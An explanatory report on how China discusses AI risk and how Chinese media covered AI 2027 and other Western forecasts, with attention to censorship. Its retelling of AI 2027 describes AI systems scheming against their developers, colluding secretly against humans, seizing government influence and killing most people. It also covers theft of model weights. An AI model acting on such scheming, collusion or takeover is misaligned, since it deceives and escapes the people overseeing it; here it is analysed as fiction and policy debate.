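# AI risk debate in China and its engagement with Western forecasts such as AI 2027

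## Who discusses AI risk in China, and in what words

Scientists, officials, companies and internet users in China debate what harms to expect from artificial intelligence and what rules should prevent them. The harms range from forbidden chatbot answers to human extinction. Some of the debate responds to writing in English, such as AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a race between the United States and China leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. How such writing reaches China depends on who passes it on and whom they answer to. It also depends on vocabulary, because the main Chinese word for the subject has no exact English equivalent.

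### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers distinguish. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, uses "AI safety" for the harm that AI systems may do through accident or misuse, and "AI security" for attacks on the systems themselves, including their data and their weights (the trained parameters). In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress national security and crime, a change that a Chinese reader could easily miss because Chinese technical writers use *anquan* for both words. Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, complains about this usage in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"). Zhao wants colleagues to write *anbao* (安保) for security, but concedes that *anquan* is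 already used in too many laws, standards and textbooks to be replaced soon.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". An English translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a footnote to the title about this ambiguity. Some analysts write "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

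For years, senior Communist Party leaders have called for ensuring that AI is "*anquan*, reliable and controllable." *Anquan* can mean "safe" or "secure," so an engineer could read the phrase as a requirement that models do no harm and that people be able to stop them, but it can also mean that the Chinese state should have secure control of the technology. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, judged from the context that the leaders had long meant national security and sovereign control over AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* interpreted the same slogan, in a 2025 essay, as a hint of worry that people might lose control of AI.

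In the rules for chatbots, *anquan* also covers political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined standards that the country's internet regulator released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month, and guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. The list also includes risks familiar outside China, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated an earlier version. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024 contributed to these standards, from which China Media Project infers that the pledge, too, puts political security first. That inference probably goes too far, because the signatories also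 promised dedicated safety teams and research on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and a company can do this work as well as control political content. The overlap does show that the ten companies knew the political meaning of *anquan* when they signed.

### The other terms

Most of the remaining vocabulary consists of translations from English.

| Term | Chinese | Meaning |
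|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) | AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work; definitions vary |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*) | AI far more capable than people at nearly everything |
| Alignment | 对齐 (*duiqi*) | Making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend |
| Loss of control | 失控 (*shikong*) | A situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system |
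| Recursive self-improvement | 递归自我改进 (*digui ziwo gaijin*) | AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster |
| Intelligence explosion | 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) | A rapid, self-feeding rise in AI capability produced by recursive self-improvement |

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous because *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose". The English version of Zhao's paper translates the term as "general-purpose AI", which would describe any large chatbot on the market. A city's plan for *tongyong rengong zhineng* is therefore not necessarily a plan to build AI that equals the human mind.

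### Before 2025

Chinese scientists took up these ideas some years before the Party leadership did. In 2021 Gao Wen, director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University, co-authored a paper on an AGI that recursively improves itself until it far surpasses humans. The paper argued that without sufficient countermeasures, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan notes that this argument was already old abroad. It was noteworthy coming from Gao because he was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials.

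In October 2023 President Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to always remain under human control. An expert committee of the science ministry had used the same phrase two years earlier. A few weeks after Xi's announcement, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at a summit in Britain. Sheehan does not treat the signature as proof of concern, because signing had few downsides for Beijing and secured it a seat in the talks.

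The Party's Central Committee went further in July 2024. The decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to supervise and regulate AI *anquan*. Sheehan inferred the meaning of the word from its context. The clause appears in a passage on public security, next to food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and AI-generated content is covered in a separate section. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, though which ones remained unclear. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology".

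### Ministries and regulators

No Chinese office is responsible for frontier AI risk as a whole. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI...*, which maps Chinese and U.S. agencies as of mid-2026, finds that in Beijing, much as in Washington, the offices with legal power mostly cannot evaluate an advanced model, and the institutes that can do so have little power.

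The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest to a general AI regulator. It governs online content, algorithms and data, and companies must file generative AI services with it before launching them. China Media Project places the CAC directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, while Asia Society places it under a Party commission on cyberspace. The difference may matter little, because Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, also directs that commission's general office and is a deputy head of the Propaganda Department.

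The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and steers investment in computing infrastructure; Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes it as a planner rather than a regulator. The Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence and threats to the state. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government outlet in September 2026 that advanced American models endangered China's critical infrastructure, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China in AI talks but cannot direct the other bodies.

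All these bodies answer to the Party leadership. Their published rules, plans, speeches and signed articles have official weight, but seldom show disagreement between offices, even where mandates overlap.

### Think tanks, laboratories and companies

State-affiliated think tanks write more freely. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to MIIT and runs safety assessments that Chinese companies can register for, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has close ties to the national security authorities. In December 2024 the head of an office there published an essay on AI and national security, which Concordia AI summarised. The dangers it lists include cyberattacks, the opacity of AI models and the possibility that China develops more slowly than other countries,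 all of which fit under *anquan*. Think-tank authors can make proposals that no ministry has adopted, so their papers are better read as hints of official thinking than as proof of policy.

University scientists have an unusually strong voice in China's debate. Sheehan observes that academics fill the government's advisory bodies, while business leaders have less eagerness and standing than American executives to shape public debate. The best-connected group, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, includes Andrew Yao, winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Xue Lan, who advises the government on technology policy; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Technical work is more spread out. In spring 2024 Concordia AI counted 11 main research groups on frontier safety, most of them at universities, and nearly 15 papers a month, up from six a month in the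 period before. The state-backed laboratories, above all the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do similar research and have close ties to the regulators. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, chairs an AI safety standards group whose vice-chairs come from two state cybersecurity centres, a research institute of the police ministry, and CAICT.

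Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities follow national goals. Even so, a prominent scientist can evidently talk about human extinction on an official stage. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao told the audience, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

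Many of these institutes deal with foreigners under a shared name, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first and suggests a looser organisation. Eight universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, though several members do. Its leaders say that the government supports it, which Singer and colleagues find credible, although they could not establish the exact relationship. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. A CnAISDA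 statement therefore carries its members' prestige, but it is uncertain whether it also carries the state's.

Much of what English-language readers know about China's AI risk debate comes from Concordia AI, which describes itself as a social enterprise and publishes a newsletter and reports on Chinese AI policy. Concordia also takes part in the debate. It wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and organises meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Its work depends on cooperation between the two sides, and it gave the hopeful reading of the slogan about "controllable" AI. China Media Project, which studies propaganda and censorship, tends towards less hopeful readings.

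Companies publish models, research papers and pledges, and answer to the CAC for any service they offer to the Chinese public. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei were among the companies that signed the December 2024 pledge, which came from an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. Nobody can enforce the pledge, but CAICT asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and tests by March 2025. DeepSeek was missing from the slightly expanded version that CnAISDA presented in July 2025, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out.

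### The layers of regulation

Ng's 2024 talk *AI Policy in China* explains Chinese AI rules in order from hard to soft. The hardest are binding regulations, mostly from the CAC, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. They require developers to register their models and run their own safety assessments. Technical standards, many of them from TC260, are softer because they are formally voluntary, but China Media Project notes that a company must meet the CAC's standards before it can legally launch a model. So far the standards deal mainly with present harms. A TC260 document of February 2024 advised developers to watch for deception and self-replication by AI, but the first draft of the national standard based on it left out such long-term risks, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found the same focus on current harms in the final standards of 2025. TC260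 has covered frontier risks at more length in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document, and CNA reports that by September 2026 China had begun to draft a mandatory standard for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Local governments add their own policies, mostly to promote the industry, and the central government sometimes extends a successful local trial to the whole country. The government announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but in March 2025 the legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research".

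### Media, platforms and two kinds of silence

Chinese readers outside the field are more likely to come across a foreign forecast on their phones than in a think-tank paper. Technology outlets such as Synced (机器之心), QbitAI (量子位) and Xinzhiyuan (新智元) publish through accounts on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Other platforms include the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the video site Bilibili and the microblogging service Weibo. Companies run all of these platforms, and the CAC supervises them. Since 2017, online services have needed a licence to publish news on politics, the economy, military affairs or diplomacy, so unlicensed technology outlets have a reason to keep to products and research. Ordinary users can post without prior approval, but platforms must verify their identities and remove illegal content, and can close their accounts.

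State censorship occurs when an authority, or a platform carrying out its legal duty, blocks or deletes content or orders changes to it. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes how this censorship now extends to AI models as well as publications. China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that a set of sample test questions lists under threats to national unity. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI returned a stock text about the government's care for all ethnic groups and named no programme. Alibaba's model named some and added praise for official policy. The test was small, with three models and a few questions, but the answers closely fit the written rules.

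Self-censorship is when an author or editor leaves something out because they expect trouble, without being ordered to. If an editor cuts a passage about the Chinese leadership from a translated American essay, readers can't tell from the published page whether an official ordered the cut or the editor feared trouble. The editor may also have cut it for length or because of a guess about what readers want. A single omission therefore can't establish censorship or self-censorship. A leaked instruction or a platform's deletion notice can establish censorship. Unless someone confesses, evidence of self-censorship is nearly always weaker, such as several outlets dropping the same sensitive passage while keeping less interesting ones, or one author writing more openly abroad than at home.

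## How AI 2027 was received in Chinese media and forums

Anyone who summarised *AI 2027* for Chinese readers in April 2025 had to decide how much to say about China's large role in the scenario. In the scenario, written by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, Chinese spies steal an American AI model, China's leaders discuss invading Taiwan, and in one of the two endings a coup brings down the government in Beijing. A summary could omit these events and still describe the technical forecast, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything.

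### What the scenario has China do

The scenario centres on a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, from a mix of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips and domestic ones roughly three years behind. DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", the General Secretary, who used to prefer factories to software, starts to nationalise AI research, makes the companies share information, and puts a giant data centre for DeepCent at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. A collective led by DeepCent soon uses nearly half of the country's AI computing power. Other Party members talk of a blockade or invasion of Taiwan.

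In AI 2027, China still lags in algorithms, so its intelligence agencies plan to steal the weights of an OpenBrain model. In February 2027 they take Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. They use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers, copy about 4% of the weights from each, and finish in under two hours. The American President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage, and both countries move military forces near Taiwan.

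By August, DeepCent is two months behind. Beijing fears losing the race and seeks an arms control treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats fail. Then OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to stop using it, but company leaders hesitate because a pause could let China take the lead. The scenario splits at this decision.

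In the race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, partly because Chinese safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary, but the American President refuses. In 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, agrees to work with Agent-4's successor against the humans on both sides. A peace treaty then puts a joint successor of the two AIs in charge, and this successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

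In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with models whose reasoning people can read. DeepCent suspects that its own model is also misaligned, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for an alignment method that merely looks promising. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly tells the American system that it does not care about China, and trades away its makers' interests for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests spread through China. AI systems sabotage the Party's crackdown, and a bloodless coup and elections follow. Countries then join a world government under "obvious US control".

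### Nine items from April 2025

The LessWrong users jeanne_ and eeeee collected the first Chinese reactions in *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025). LessWrong is a forum popular with AI safety researchers. They searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find more items. They focused on 4 to 7 April, the first days after the scenario's release, and found nine items in all. The table sorts these by which parts of the scenario each one kept. "Not reported" means the study does not describe how the item dealt with that point.

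| Item | US–China race | Theft of the weights | Chinese AI's betrayal | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Intelligence Era article (WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper) | Left out | Left out | Left out | Race only, up to December 2027 |
| Zhihu thread | Debated | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Video by 7okis (Bilibili) | Kept | Probably kept | Not reported | Slowdown only, without the protests |
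| Interview excerpt (Bilibili) | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Post by AI鱼博士 (Weibo) | Brief mention | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Liu Wei's blog | Kept | Kept | Kept | Race only, up to October 2027 |
| "A Science Fiction Article" (Juejin) | Kept | Kept | Deal with the Chinese AI kept | Both |
| Liu Pangpang's post (Tencent News) | One line, with a joke | Left out | Left out | Not reported |
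| Yumiok (personal site) | Left out | Left out | Left out | Race only, up to late 2027 |

jeanne_ and eeeee conclude that many accounts drop China and keep the technical story, while less regulated places such as personal blogs engage more with the politics. The table roughly supports this. The fullest versions appeared on Liu Wei's blog and on Juejin, a site for programmers, where an anonymous author called the scenario science fiction and retold even the parts about Taiwan. The label may have given the author some cover. With 24 views by 18 April, however, the post may have needed none.

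The most substantial piece was by Liu Wei, who argued that the forecast neglects limits on energy and training data. He also compared its dates with the later ones given by forecasting sites, surveys of AI researchers and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. He thinly disguised China as "East Big" (东大) and described both the theft and the betrayal. His blog runs on WordPress, which is hard to use from mainland China, so he may live elsewhere. If he does, we can infer little from his frankness about what a mainland author could risk.

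Some of the omissions could have innocent explanations. The interview excerpt is 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation that Kokotajlo and Alexander had with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The uploader subtitled only the first four sections. The missing part includes "Race with China" and "Misalignment", and jeanne_ and eeeee, who checked that the account did not post the rest separately, suspect an editorial choice. But the missing part also includes a section on whether superintelligence can transform science, which a censor would have no reason to cut, so the uploader may simply have tired of subtitling.

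Liu Pangpang's post on Tencent News also keeps more of the geopolitics than the study suggests. jeanne_ and eeeee write that he removed all geopolitical context, but the timeline they translate from his post includes the line that China "fully awakens" in mid-2026. Liu adds, with a smiley, that China has surely woken up ahead of schedule. jeanne_ and eeeee also fault him for presenting "adversarial misalignment" without the US-China rivalry. In *AI 2027* that phrase describes an AI that schemes against its own developers, so he could explain it correctly without mentioning China.

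The nine items are also not independent. Several give the scenario's length as 76 pages, when it has 71, and they often pick the same milestones. jeanne_ and eeeee infer that the writers copied from one another. Yumiok repeats the wrong page count from the New Intelligence Era headline. It may also have left out China because that article did, in which case two of the clearest omissions in the table result from a single decision.

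Audience sizes varied widely. The Zhihu thread drew 155,480 views, 238 followers and at least 36 answers within days. The interview excerpt had 844 views, and Liu Pangpang's post had one like and one comment. The 7okis video had 105 views, as did the only full Chinese translation that jeanne_ and eeeee found, which was credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model. jeanne_ and eeeee describe engagement as uniformly low, which doesn't fit the Zhihu figures. They have no readership figures for the New Intelligence Era article, which probably reached more people than the videos and blogs combined. Researchers did not make a larger count of articles and readers until 2026.

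### The abridged timeline

New Intelligence Era (新智元, Xinzhiyuan) published its article less than a day after AI 2027 came out. The article appeared first on WeChat, then on Sina Finance, a large financial news site, and then on The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news site with a livelier style than most state media. According to the headline, superintelligence will take over the world in 2027 and humans will become NPCs, the background characters in a video game.

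The article opens with a timeline of eight entries. The table compares this timeline with the original AI 2027 chapters through the end of 2027. For the last two months, it uses the race ending.

| Date | *AI 2027* | New Intelligence Era |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | First, unreliable AI agents | – |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the biggest data centres ever | World's most expensive AI; computing power reaches 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) |
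| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster | Programming becomes automated |
| Mid-2026 | **China nationalises its AI research** | – |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs | AI replaces some jobs |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 trains continuously | – |
| February 2027 | **China steals Agent-2** | – |
| March 2027 | Breakthroughs produce Agent-3 | Breakthrough; Agent-2 is born |
| April 2027 | OpenBrain tries to align Agent-3 | – |
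| May 2027 | Washington tightens security | – |
| June 2027 | AIs do most of the research | AI learns self-improvement, catches up with human researchers |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI | AGI is achieved |
| August 2027 | **Both governments prepare for conflict** | – |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses human researchers and schemes against OpenBrain | Agent-4 surpasses human AI researchers |
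| October 2027 | A leak leads to government oversight | – |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve itself | – |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 gains influence over the government | Agent-5 consolidates power; humans have a few months of control left |

The summary leaves out all three chapters in which China is a main subject (in bold) and six others, including those on alignment and oversight. Cutting nine of the seventeen chapters at random would remove all three Chinese ones about one time in eight. An editor choosing chapters for drama would be unlikely to drop the theft of an American AI model by Chinese spies and keep "AI replaces some jobs".

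Ignorance of the theft is an unlikely explanation. The article ends with doubts from Ali Farhadi, who heads an American AI research institute, and Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist. Roose had written a column about the scenario, which The Star reprinted in Malaysia as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The column mentions Chinese spies in its third sentence. Whoever quoted Roose had probably read about the theft in both the scenario and the column.

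jeanne_ and eeeee leave open whether the author, an editor, the publisher's guidelines or an official was responsible. The order of publication gives a hint. If Sina Finance and The Paper took over the WeChat text unchanged, the cuts were already in it. A specific order from above is also hard to imagine within a day, for an English website that few people in China had heard of. More likely the outlet followed a habit. A technology publisher without a licence for political news has good reason to leave the Party leadership and Taiwan alone, whatever the article is about. This would be self-censorship, although nobody involved has confirmed it.

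The cuts also changed the argument. In the original, Agent-4 is dangerous because alignment failed, and fear of China is the main reason OpenBrain does not stop it when the warning signs appear. The Chinese timeline kept the machine takeover in 2027 but left out both reasons. It also omitted the second ending of AI 2027, in which people keep control of the American system.

### The Zhihu thread

Readers on Zhihu discussed what the news article had removed. The thread began on 4 April with a question about the former OpenAI researcher's predictions. Zhihu promoted the thread to its trending posts, then locked it by 7 April. Contributors referred to Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, all prominent in the English-language debate. jeanne_ and eeeee take this as a sign that many contributors had read the original in English.

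The most common complaint was that AI 2027 was biased against China. One user asked why former OpenAI people hated China when, by the user's count, 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants. Others responded with hostility of their own, calling for a harder line towards the United States or for reunification with Taiwan. President Trump had just announced sweeping tariffs, which probably made the reaction worse.

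The complaint is half right about the scenario. China does smuggle chips and steal a model, but AI 2027 also credits DeepCent with impressive work on limited computing power, and it portrays the American side unfavourably too. OpenBrain keeps a dangerous model running, and Washington ignores Beijing's requests for a treaty and plans attacks on Chinese data centres. Chinese readers had a better case against the slowdown ending. AI 2027 presents it as "a more hopeful way things could end", but for China it means a coup and American dominance. AI 2027 does say that it does not endorse many of the choices in either branch.

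The bias matters less to the scenario's central argument, which requires OpenBrain to have a competitor so close that it dares not pause. The race would run much the same way if DeepCent built good models of its own instead of relying on theft. A LessWrong commenter said this change would also have made DeepCent easier to take seriously, because after the success of DeepSeek and Chinese electric cars, the theft sounds like more "China bad" noise.

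Hu Yiming placed AI 2027 within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" in circles around OpenAI, a reference to the American project that built the atomic bomb. Hu accepted that AI might progress quickly, but questioned the forecast's assumptions about how hard alignment is. Much of the scenario depends on these assumptions. Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own because OpenBrain can train a model to look honest but cannot check whether it is honest. AI 2027 admits great uncertainty about these assumptions, and concedes that if AI systems still reason in readable English when they automate AI research, people will notice misalignment far more easily and the story will turn out better.

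Hu also warned against developing AGI behind closed doors and criticised the scenario's treatment of chip export controls. *AI 2027* presents secrecy as a danger too. In the scenario, a handful of executives and officials decide everyone's future because the public is months behind what the company has built. But the scenario gives a reason not to simply publish the weights, since a version of Agent-3 is so useful for making biological weapons that officials fear for civilisation if terrorists obtain it.

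Zhang Shengwu doubted the dates because he thought political instability and human behaviour could disrupt both the timetable and the work on alignment. AI 2027 partly accepts this objection. It describes its account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, and says the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

Two other contributors, Zhao Ling and Trisimo Cui Simo, dismissed AI 2027 as "semi-science fiction" and suspected that it was written to influence American policy. The label partly fits the later chapters, which depict one path among many, but the label alone doesn't identify a step that cannot happen. The forecast could also be accurate even if it was written to influence policy.

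AI 2027 stated in April 2025 that its scenario was "not a recommendation" and that proposals would follow. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a July 2026 report that recommends an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, and quoted Larsen in support of it. The Zhihu critics were therefore right to expect a political programme, but this one would slow American companies as well as Chinese ones. The report came fifteen months after the scenario, so it cannot prove what anyone intended in 2025.

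A minority on the thread took the forecast more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record. One of them, a user called Arima Kana, stayed critical of the scenario but pointed out that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had written a year-by-year forecast up to 2026, in which he predicted AI models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander compares that forecast to a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed.

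That is an impressive result and a good reason not to dismiss the new scenario. But it is a single forecast, and Alexander is hardly a neutral judge of his co-author. Success in predicting near-term trends also supports the chapters on 2025 and 2026 more than it supports the intelligence explosion and the secret treaty between machines, which commenters in the thread mostly argued about.

### Later coverage

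Chinese-language media returned to the scenario whenever Kokotajlo's team revised its dates. In January 2026, the Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times* reported in *「超級智慧」摧毀人類?* that the team now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. It quoted Kokotajlo's admission that things were going more slowly than in the scenario. The article drew on Britain's *Guardian* and was written for Taiwanese readers, so it is not evidence of mainland opinion.

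By late summer the mood on mainland sites had changed. On 31 August the portal NetEase ran an article tagged "AI 2027", with a headline that translates as "AI's most terrifying prophecy has come true, step by step" (网易's *AI最恐怖的预言，一步步成真了* (2026)). Such headlines are written to attract clicks, but NetEase evidently expected readers to recognise the prophecy, or at least care about it. Sixteen months earlier, most of the first posts had found almost no audience.

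New Intelligence Era, which had produced the abridged timeline, returned to the subject on 12 November 2026 in *前OpenAI研究员改口*, an article on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). Kokotajlo's team had just moved its forecast earlier. Its members now thought that an AI able to do all of a researcher's work better than the best humans would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Shortly before, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the team, had given only a 50% chance of such a system arriving before 2029. The article reports that he felt fear, sadness and anger at the result.

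The new forecast rested mainly on an investigation of the American company Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Kokotajlo said that if METR is right, AI-driven research has sped up about five months earlier than in the scenario.

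New Intelligence Era had announced the rule of the machines in April 2025, but it handled these numbers with some care. It told readers that other assumptions give a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, that the 80% is a subjective estimate, and that METR's public report omits the evidence for ruling out extra computing power as the cause.

These articles check the scenario's timetable for AI research, but they do not settle whether China "woke up" in mid-2026. That depends on what the state and the companies did with their chips and researchers.

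### Censorship as a signal

jeanne_ and eeeee propose to use such coverage as a measuring instrument. They noticed that people in China could open the scenario's website without a VPN, the software that gets around the country's internet filters, even though it describes a coup in Beijing. Chinese accounts of the same scenario, meanwhile, had often lost their political content. The two writers argue that changes in this pattern could reveal how seriously the leadership takes AGI.

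They would expect Beijing to block foreign forecasts more consistently, especially those about competition with China, if it came to see AGI as central to national security. They would also expect more uniform discussion at home and an official line on China's AI ambitions. If forecasts keep circulating freely, AGI is perhaps not yet a priority for Beijing. They consider this an imperfect indicator to be read alongside others, and warn against making too much of the New Intelligence Era article.

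The proposal works only if the Chinese government would treat the website differently depending on whether it took AGI seriously. Commenters on LessWrong gave several reasons to doubt this. China's filters block sites on a list, and even popular new sites can stay off it for months, so the censors may never have seen this one. jeanne_ and eeeee themselves suggest that censors care most about content that could mobilise crowds, which an English text with few readers cannot do. Another commenter supposed that the censors can tell a prediction from a call to action. In that case, a leadership worried about AGI might even want people to read a warning about a race that ends badly for China too. The leadership could also be debating AGI intensely in private while leaving the website open.

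The omissions are ambiguous for a different reason. The omitted topics, such as the Party leadership, espionage and Taiwan, are sensitive in China with or without AI, so an editor would treat them carefully in any article. The machines' seizure of power, however, stayed in the headline. The nine items show that in April 2025 a Chinese outlet could tell a mass audience that AI might soon escape human control. This is evidence of what editors considered safe to print, not of what the leadership believed.

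Even an account free of mainland censorship may omit DeepCent, the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal. A column in *Business Weekly Taiwan* of 24 April 2025, which a commenter posted under the study, mentions none of them. It covers Kokotajlo's career, his earlier predictions and the danger that governments and companies race ahead. Roose, by contrast, put the spies at the top of his column. Two articles cannot establish how often writers normally omit these details, but the Taiwanese column shows that a writer may leave out all three for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of space.

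Events in 2026 suggest that Beijing can be concerned about AI without blocking foreign forecasts. The minister of state security's September warning about American models shows that at least part of the leadership was by then treating frontier AI as a security matter. Two months later, Phoenix still carried a long article on the new forecast by Kokotajlo's team. This evidence is weak because a forecast about research at an American company is less politically sensitive than one about a coup in Beijing.

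A better test would follow the same outlets over several years and compare their cuts to apolitical articles about AGI with their cuts to political articles unrelated to AGI. If they began cutting passages from the first kind while their treatment of the second stayed the same, AGI itself would have become sensitive. One commenter asked for the same study of Western coverage, which would at least show how often journalists who don't face censorship leave out China.

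## How four Western essays on superintelligence were covered in China

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in May 2026, was the first larger count of Chinese coverage. It examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four English-language texts, one of them AI 2027. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who reads Chinese and was last posted to Hong Kong, did the research as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. He concludes that Western writers on AI safety have more impact on the Chinese debate than they may think. His figures are good evidence that many people in China came across these essays, but it is much harder to tell whether the essays changed anyone's mind or any rule.

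### The essays and their coverage

*Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the United States should sustain its dominance in AI through a new Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from developing superintelligence. The most recent essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic. It argues that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could be one or two years away, and that people can overcome its dangers if they act decisively and carefully. The 38-page essay came out on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

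The table gives Duff's main figures for each essay.

| Essay | Chinese articles | Estimated readership | Share that mention US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
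| All four | 61 | – | 43% |

Duff sees an upward trend in these numbers and suggests that the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025 may partly explain it, but the order of publication doesn't fit this well. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out only weeks after DeepSeek's breakthrough and had the least coverage of the four, while AI 2027 came out a month later and had more than three times as much. Differences between the essays probably mattered more than their dates. AI 2027 is a story that ends in catastrophe, and Amodei runs one of the world's leading AI companies, whereas a paper on deterrence between states is less suited to a technology outlet. Duff also suggests that the subject of *Superintelligence Strategy* was more sensitive, and less interesting to readers who mainly want to know what AI will be able to do.

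Some of the coverage of Aschenbrenner had little to do with his thesis. A second wave of articles appeared about a year after the essay, when his hedge fund reported high returns, which gave Chinese financial media a reason to introduce him to investors.

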